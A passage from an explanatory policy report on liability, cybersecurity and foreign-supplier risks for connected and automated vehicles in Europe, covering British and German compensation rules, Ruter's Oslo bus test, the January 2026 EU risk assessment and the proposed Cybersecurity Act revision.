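| Responsible for safe operation | Manufacturer, holder and technical supervisor, each with separate duties | Authorised self-driving entity, plus a licensed operator if nobody on board can take over |
| Pays the victim first | The holder's motor insurer | The vehicle's motor insurer |
| Proof the victim needs | The vehicle's operation caused the harm | The vehicle caused the accident while driving itself |
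| Person in the driving seat | A passenger when the vehicle needs no driver | Covered by the insurer, and mostly immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives |
| Recourse | Product liability or negligence | Product liability or negligence |

The result for the injured cyclist is much the same in Germany and Britain, because an insurer pays without proof of a defect. Germany caps the holder's no-fault liability for injuries at €10 million per accident for automated driving, twice the ordinary limit. In Britain, an earlier act from 2018 governs payment, and the insurer may reduce or refuse payment to an insured person who failed to install a safety-critical update that they knew or should have known about.

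Britain and Germany differ more on who faces penalties. Britain can fine the authorised entity or withdraw its authorisation, which puts pressure on the company that can correct the software. In Germany, the technical supervisor can be personally liable for negligence, despite depending on information sent by the vehicle. If hundreds of vehicles sent requests for help at once, as in San Francisco, it would be unfair to blame a supervisor who answered too late. The holder should be responsible for employing enough supervisors.

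The British system is not yet fully in operation. The transport ministry confirmed in April 2026 that it would start issuing permits for automated passenger services that spring, according to Browne Jacobson's *EVs and autonomy*. Thatcham Research, an insurer-funded vehicle research centre, still wanted clearer guidance on insurance and liability, according to Insurance Times' *If safety is the promise of automated vehicles*.

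In Britain, claims against manufacturers also still follow rules based on the 1985 directive, so insurers there may find it harder to recover money for faulty software. Northern Ireland, however, has to adopt the new EU rules by the same deadline as the member states, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out.

### The 2020 expert group on responsibility

Compensation does not settle who was to blame. In September 2020 an expert group appointed by the Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, five of them on responsibility:

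- Specify the duties of everyone involved, including manufacturers, operators, authorities and users.
- Encourage a culture in which engineers and companies take these duties seriously.
- Ensure that somebody can explain why a vehicle behaved as it did.
- Attribute moral and legal blame fairly, so that users do not answer for things they could not control.
- Create fair and effective ways to compensate victims.

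One objection comes from the philosophical debate on "responsibility gaps", which can arise when a machine that learns causes harm although its designers, owner and supervisor all did their duty. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people would still look for someone to punish, and might find nobody who deserved it. The expert group responded by assigning duties in advance, which narrows the gap but cannot close it, because a crash can still happen when everyone has followed the rules.

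This is a good reason to separate compensation from blame, as German traffic law and the product liability rules do. The European Parliament went further in October 2020 and asked for no-fault liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission did not propose it. Insurers generally replied that motor insurance already compensated victims quickly and that a separate system for automated cars would add disputes about which system applied. The first case supports the insurers on payment.

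Manufacturers are more worried about having to explain their systems, which could reveal trade secrets. The new directive's disclosure rules are a reasonable compromise, but they work only if someone sues. A cyclist who has been paid in full by the motor insurer has little reason to sue, and the insurer may decide that recovering the money would cost too much. Without a public investigation, people outside the companies might never find out why the taxi acted on the message.

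## From 2025: foreign suppliers and remote control of vehicles

In August 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was new and made by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter wanted to know whether the buses' cameras could send out images and whether a manufacturer could affect a bus remotely.

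The cameras had no internet connection, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates. Yutong could also use a Romanian SIM card to reach the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

Ruter found the access but only inferred what Yutong could do with it. It did not report using the access to stop the bus, or finding any sign that Yutong had done so. Others soon described the result more strongly. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), wrote that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", though it also quoted Ruter's more cautious wording. The NIS Cooperation Group later cited the test as the discovery of an "undisclosed functionality" for stopping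 the vehicle, although Ruter had described access for updates and diagnostics.

The comparison was also uneven. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'* criticised the choice of an older VDL bus with no online functions. A new European bus with remote updates might well give its manufacturer similar access, so the test is good evidence about connected buses but weak evidence that Chinese ones are different.

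Yutong complained that Ruter had communicated with it only on request, and hesitantly. It also told the press that it obeyed the law and used vehicle data only for maintenance and improvements. This statement does not address the main concern, which was about commands sent to the bus rather than data sent from it.

Ruter kept its fleet of around 300 Yutong buses on the road. The systems inside each bus have few links with each other, and the critical functions have only one connection to the outside, so Ruter can isolate those functions fairly easily. It is developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the buses. Ruter compared the buses' functions to those of a 2016 car and warned that more integrated models would be harder to secure.

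A delay protects well against a sudden command to stop, but less well against a harmful function hidden in a normal-looking update, because that function could stay inactive until long after the inspection.

### Why every manufacturer has a way in

Without remote access, a manufacturer has to recall every affected vehicle to repair a software fault, as Fiat Chrysler did with the Jeep. The vehicle checks the digital signature on each update and rejects software that the manufacturer has not signed. This protects it against outsiders, but a harmful update from the manufacturer would pass the check because the manufacturer holds the signing key.

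Anti-theft services are another way to control vehicles remotely. Ford, Volvo, Nissan, BMW and Stellantis all offer functions that can immobilise a stolen car or disable some of its features. In 2022 a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled machines that Russian forces had taken from Ukraine. Manufacturers normally need the owner's consent and work with the police, but the vehicle cannot check whether anyone has respected these legal limits.

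Immobilisation usually prevents a parked car from starting, which is much safer than stopping it on a motorway. An update to the brakes or steering has no built-in limit that confines its effects to parked cars.

Outsiders can sometimes exploit the manufacturer's remote access too. In 2024 a security researcher showed that weaknesses in Kia's online services let an attacker locate, unlock and start a car using only its number plate. Ruter's experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

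### The EU risk assessment of January 2026

The NIS Cooperation Group's assessment of connected and automated vehicles is dated 30 January 2026, and the Commission published it two weeks later. National experts scored the risks for impact and likelihood. Government delegates then discussed the results in a workshop and drew up the conclusions.

The experts rated 14 of the 107 risks "critical" in impact and "medium" in likelihood, the highest combination of scores they gave. They did not consider any critical risk highly likely.

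| Target or source of the attack | Top risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 3 | A hostile state has the software trained to misread certain situations |
| Vehicle controls and battery | 3 | An attack makes the battery overheat and burn |
| Communication systems | 1 | An attacker uses them to reach other systems in the car |
| Sensors | 2 | An attacker gets from the sensors into other systems |
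| Charging | 1 | A charger overcharges the battery |
| Back ends and shared software | 2 | An attacker manipulates an over-the-air update |
| Suppliers under state pressure | 2 | A government forces a manufacturer to hide harmful functions |

The group found that type-approval rules, including UN Regulations 155 and 156, already address ten of the 14 risks if manufacturers apply them properly. The charging risk falls mainly under NIS2. The other three involve a hostile state, and the group considered current protection against them inadequate. Type-approval exists mainly to ensure traffic safety, and it relies on manufacturers to manage threats to their own vehicles. A manufacturer acting under pressure from its government could bypass many of those controls.

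Parts suppliers could also face this pressure. A car sold under a European brand may use a control unit, sensor or cloud service from a company in another jurisdiction, so the brand is a poor guide to who can access the car's controls.

Tampering with the training of driving software would be especially hard to detect, because the software's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, learned from examples, that an inspector cannot read like ordinary instructions. Tampered software could drive normally in every approval test and fail only when a particular pattern appeared. In 2020 researchers achieved a similar effect from outside the car. They made a driver assistance system stop a car in the road by briefly showing a false road sign on a digital billboard. The group knew of no real attack aimed directly at a vehicle's AI.

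The group considered coercion of a supplier "not highly likely" but said it could be devastating, causing deaths and serious material damage. It gave no probability, but even a small annual risk grows over a vehicle's life. Over 15 years, an annual chance of one in 1,000 would grow to about 1.5 per cent, and one in 100 to about 14 per cent. An expert rating such as "medium" cannot distinguish between these two risks, which would justify very different spending.

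The assessment is also not binding, and it largely leaves out honest mistakes. It contains careless errors too. It puts the EU's 2024 imports of cars and other vehicles from China at €781 billion, which is more than the EU's total goods imports from China that year, and it gives the number of chargers in the survey by Szakály and colleagues as 235 instead of 325. Neither error affects the argument about suppliers, but they are a reason to check the assessment's figures before using them.

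Many of the experts worried about chargers, which they said companies often build without adequate safety measures or backups. The group asked charge point operators to apply the NIS2 measures quickly and asked the Commission to study how an attack on chargers could affect the European grid.

Its main recommendation was that the Commission and member states find "proportionate measures" to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, meaning those that a hostile state could pressure. The group treats the term as a working concept and names no company. The priorities are communication systems, driving software and controls that can receive remote updates. The group also wants every member state to have rules that let it restrict or exclude such suppliers.

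### Data sent abroad

A foreign government might also want a manufacturer's data. Cars with cameras and satellite navigation can record who visits a military base, when they arrive and what the surroundings look like. The NIS Cooperation Group pointed out that some countries' intelligence laws require companies to hand over any data they hold.

The experts scored the impact of this risk lower because such data collection is already happening. This reasoning is odd, since that makes the risk more likely but no less harmful.

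The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries without equivalent protection, but the EU has no comprehensive rules for non-personal data, even though such data could reveal how a city's roads and power grid work. The group therefore recommended guidelines, based on reciprocity, for keeping sensitive non-personal data within a particular territory, known as data localisation.

Since 2021, China has required companies to store important vehicle data in the country, including data on traffic near military sites and on the operation of charging networks. The EU could impose similar limits on companies from countries that restrict European ones.

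Storing data in Europe protects it less than it seems to. Yutong says it keeps data from its European vehicles in Frankfurt, but the location of a server does not determine who can log in to it. If staff abroad have access, their government can order them to use it. Local storage also would not have prevented the Cariad leak, which resulted from a badly configured system. Useful guidelines would have to limit remote access and how much data companies collect, as well as where they store it.

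### The toolbox and the Cybersecurity Act

The Commission published the vehicle assessment together with the ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox, a set of common methods for judging suppliers of information and communication technology. The toolbox recommends assessing critical suppliers, buying from more than one supplier and reducing dependence on high-risk ones. The group will review progress after a year, according to the European Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* (2026).

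Buying from several suppliers helps a bus company more than a motorist. If a city has 200 buses from each of three manufacturers, a command from one manufacturer could stop 200 buses, and the other 400 could maintain a reduced service. A car usually has one supplier for its brake control unit, and that car is no safer if other cars use a different supplier.

The toolbox is voluntary. The Commission had proposed binding powers on 20 January 2026, in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act often called CSA2. The original proposal would work roughly as follows:

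1. The Commission or at least three member states request an EU-wide risk assessment of a supply chain.
2. The assessment identifies the most important digital assets, the threats to them and their weaknesses.
3. The Commission can designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, which can make suppliers linked to it high-risk. It can also designate a supplier directly.
4. The EU can then restrict or ban those suppliers' components in the assets concerned.

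The proposal covers 18 critical sectors, including transport and energy. It sets a fixed phase-out only for mobile networks, whose operators would have up to 36 months to remove high-risk components from key assets, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). A ban on components in vehicles or chargers would need a further decision. Because the proposal focuses on critical sectors, it applies more readily to bus operators and charging companies than to private motorists, whose cars are not critical infrastructure.

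Member states generally supported the aim but disagreed about the powers. By May, several had asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU could act on this legal basis, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). National security is each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties, and excluding a supplier because a foreign government might coerce it looks more like a national security decision than a product standard. In June, telecoms ministers called the mechanism for excluding suppliers the most controversial part of the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

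At the end of November, governments reportedly abandoned the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, reported that the governments would keep the power to ban equipment from individual companies. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch MEP, objected that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

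The change makes the rules more precise but slower to apply. Designating a country could have affected hundreds of component makers at once, as well as companies such as Volvo Cars, which is based in Sweden but mostly belongs to the Chinese group Geely. Without that power, the EU has to make a case against each company separately, and a part may pass through several companies before it reaches a car. But a company would have a better chance to show that it had removed the risk, for example by giving up remote access.

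None of this is law yet. In April, Parliament provisionally planned to hold a committee vote in January 2027 and a plenary vote in March, according to Tar and Newman (2026). Parliament could still try to restore the country designation in its negotiations with the Council.

### The American ban and national limits in Europe

The United States chose a much simpler rule. In January 2025 its Commerce Department banned connected cars containing certain technology from suppliers linked to China or Russia. The ban covers software for external communication and automated driving from model year 2027, and communication hardware from model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build the cars there.

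The rule gives companies clear dates and does not require the government to prove that a particular supplier is dangerous. It excludes vehicles heavier than about 4.5 tonnes, so it would not have covered the bus in the Oslo test. The ban caused relatively little disruption in the United States, where high tariffs had already kept out nearly all Chinese-brand cars. A similar ban would be harder for the EU, because by 2024 China had become the largest exporter of vehicles to the EU by volume.

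European governments have taken smaller steps:

- In 2025 the British defence ministry restricted parking for cars with Chinese components at some sensitive sites, according to press reports.
- The Czech cybersecurity agency warned that year about products that send data to China or that companies manage from there, including cars.
- Poland's armed forces barred Chinese-made cars from their sites in February 2026.
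- Lithuania passed a law that stops Chinese companies from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations.

Restrictions at military sites cost little and address a specific risk, but a car can still film the entrance from a public road. The Lithuanian approach is a more useful model for buses and chargers because it lets owners keep the equipment but ends the manufacturer's control over it.

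### Whether excluding suppliers would help

Supporters of exclusion argue that technical checks cannot make a supplier trustworthy if its government can force it to misuse legitimate access. They also point out that China is replacing European technology for similar reasons. In June 2025 a Chinese state-owned utility sought to replace the European controllers of 67 wind turbines that were neither broken nor outdated, according to *Secure and controllable*, a commentary from the European foreign policy institute ECFR.

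China rejects the idea that a supplier's country indicates anything about the supplier's security. It told the World Trade Organization in June 2026 that the EU's criteria were arbitrary and discriminatory, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

Cost is a more practical objection. SEO Amsterdam Economics, a research firm, estimated that the original proposal could cost Dutch businesses between €290 million and €2.2 billion in its first year, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). The Netherlands China Business Council, which represents companies that trade with China, commissioned the study. The range is wide and covers many sectors besides transport, so it gives little indication of what restricting vehicle suppliers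 would cost.

In October 2025, after the Dutch government intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia, China retaliated by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factories. The chips were cheap and simple, but carmakers in several countries soon warned that they might have to stop production.

Excluding suppliers could also slow the switch to electric vehicles. If a bus company had to replace 300 buses early at €450,000 each, it would spend €135 million that could otherwise have gone towards replacing diesel buses. If a firewall cost €5,000 per bus, protecting the same fleet would cost €1.5 million. Real prices vary, but the difference is large enough that operators should try isolating a vehicle before they scrap it. The EU's Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, supported a common framework but asked for realistic transition plans, according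 to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

Critics also warn that excluding some foreign suppliers could create a false sense of security, because European and American suppliers have weaknesses too. In 2022 researchers found serious flaws in the online systems of many manufacturers, including BMW, Porsche and Ferrari. This is a good reason not to rely on exclusion alone, but it does not refute the case for exclusion, because a manufacturer that discovers a breach will normally try to close it, whereas one forced to follow orders may hide it.

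The case for exclusion is therefore strongest for new equipment that can be updated remotely, controls brakes, steering or large amounts of electricity, and cannot be isolated by its owner. For other equipment, local control offers more protection for the money, and it protects against a hacked European manufacturer as well as a coerced Chinese one.

Private motorists, unlike bus companies and charge point operators, cannot employ people to check incoming software. One solution would be for cars to accept updates to critical functions only if an independent body in the EU has also signed them. That body could not find every hidden function in 200 million lines of code, but the requirement would prevent a manufacturer from changing the braking software of a whole fleet overnight on its own. The second check would have to be quick, because some updates repair flaws that attackers are already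 using.
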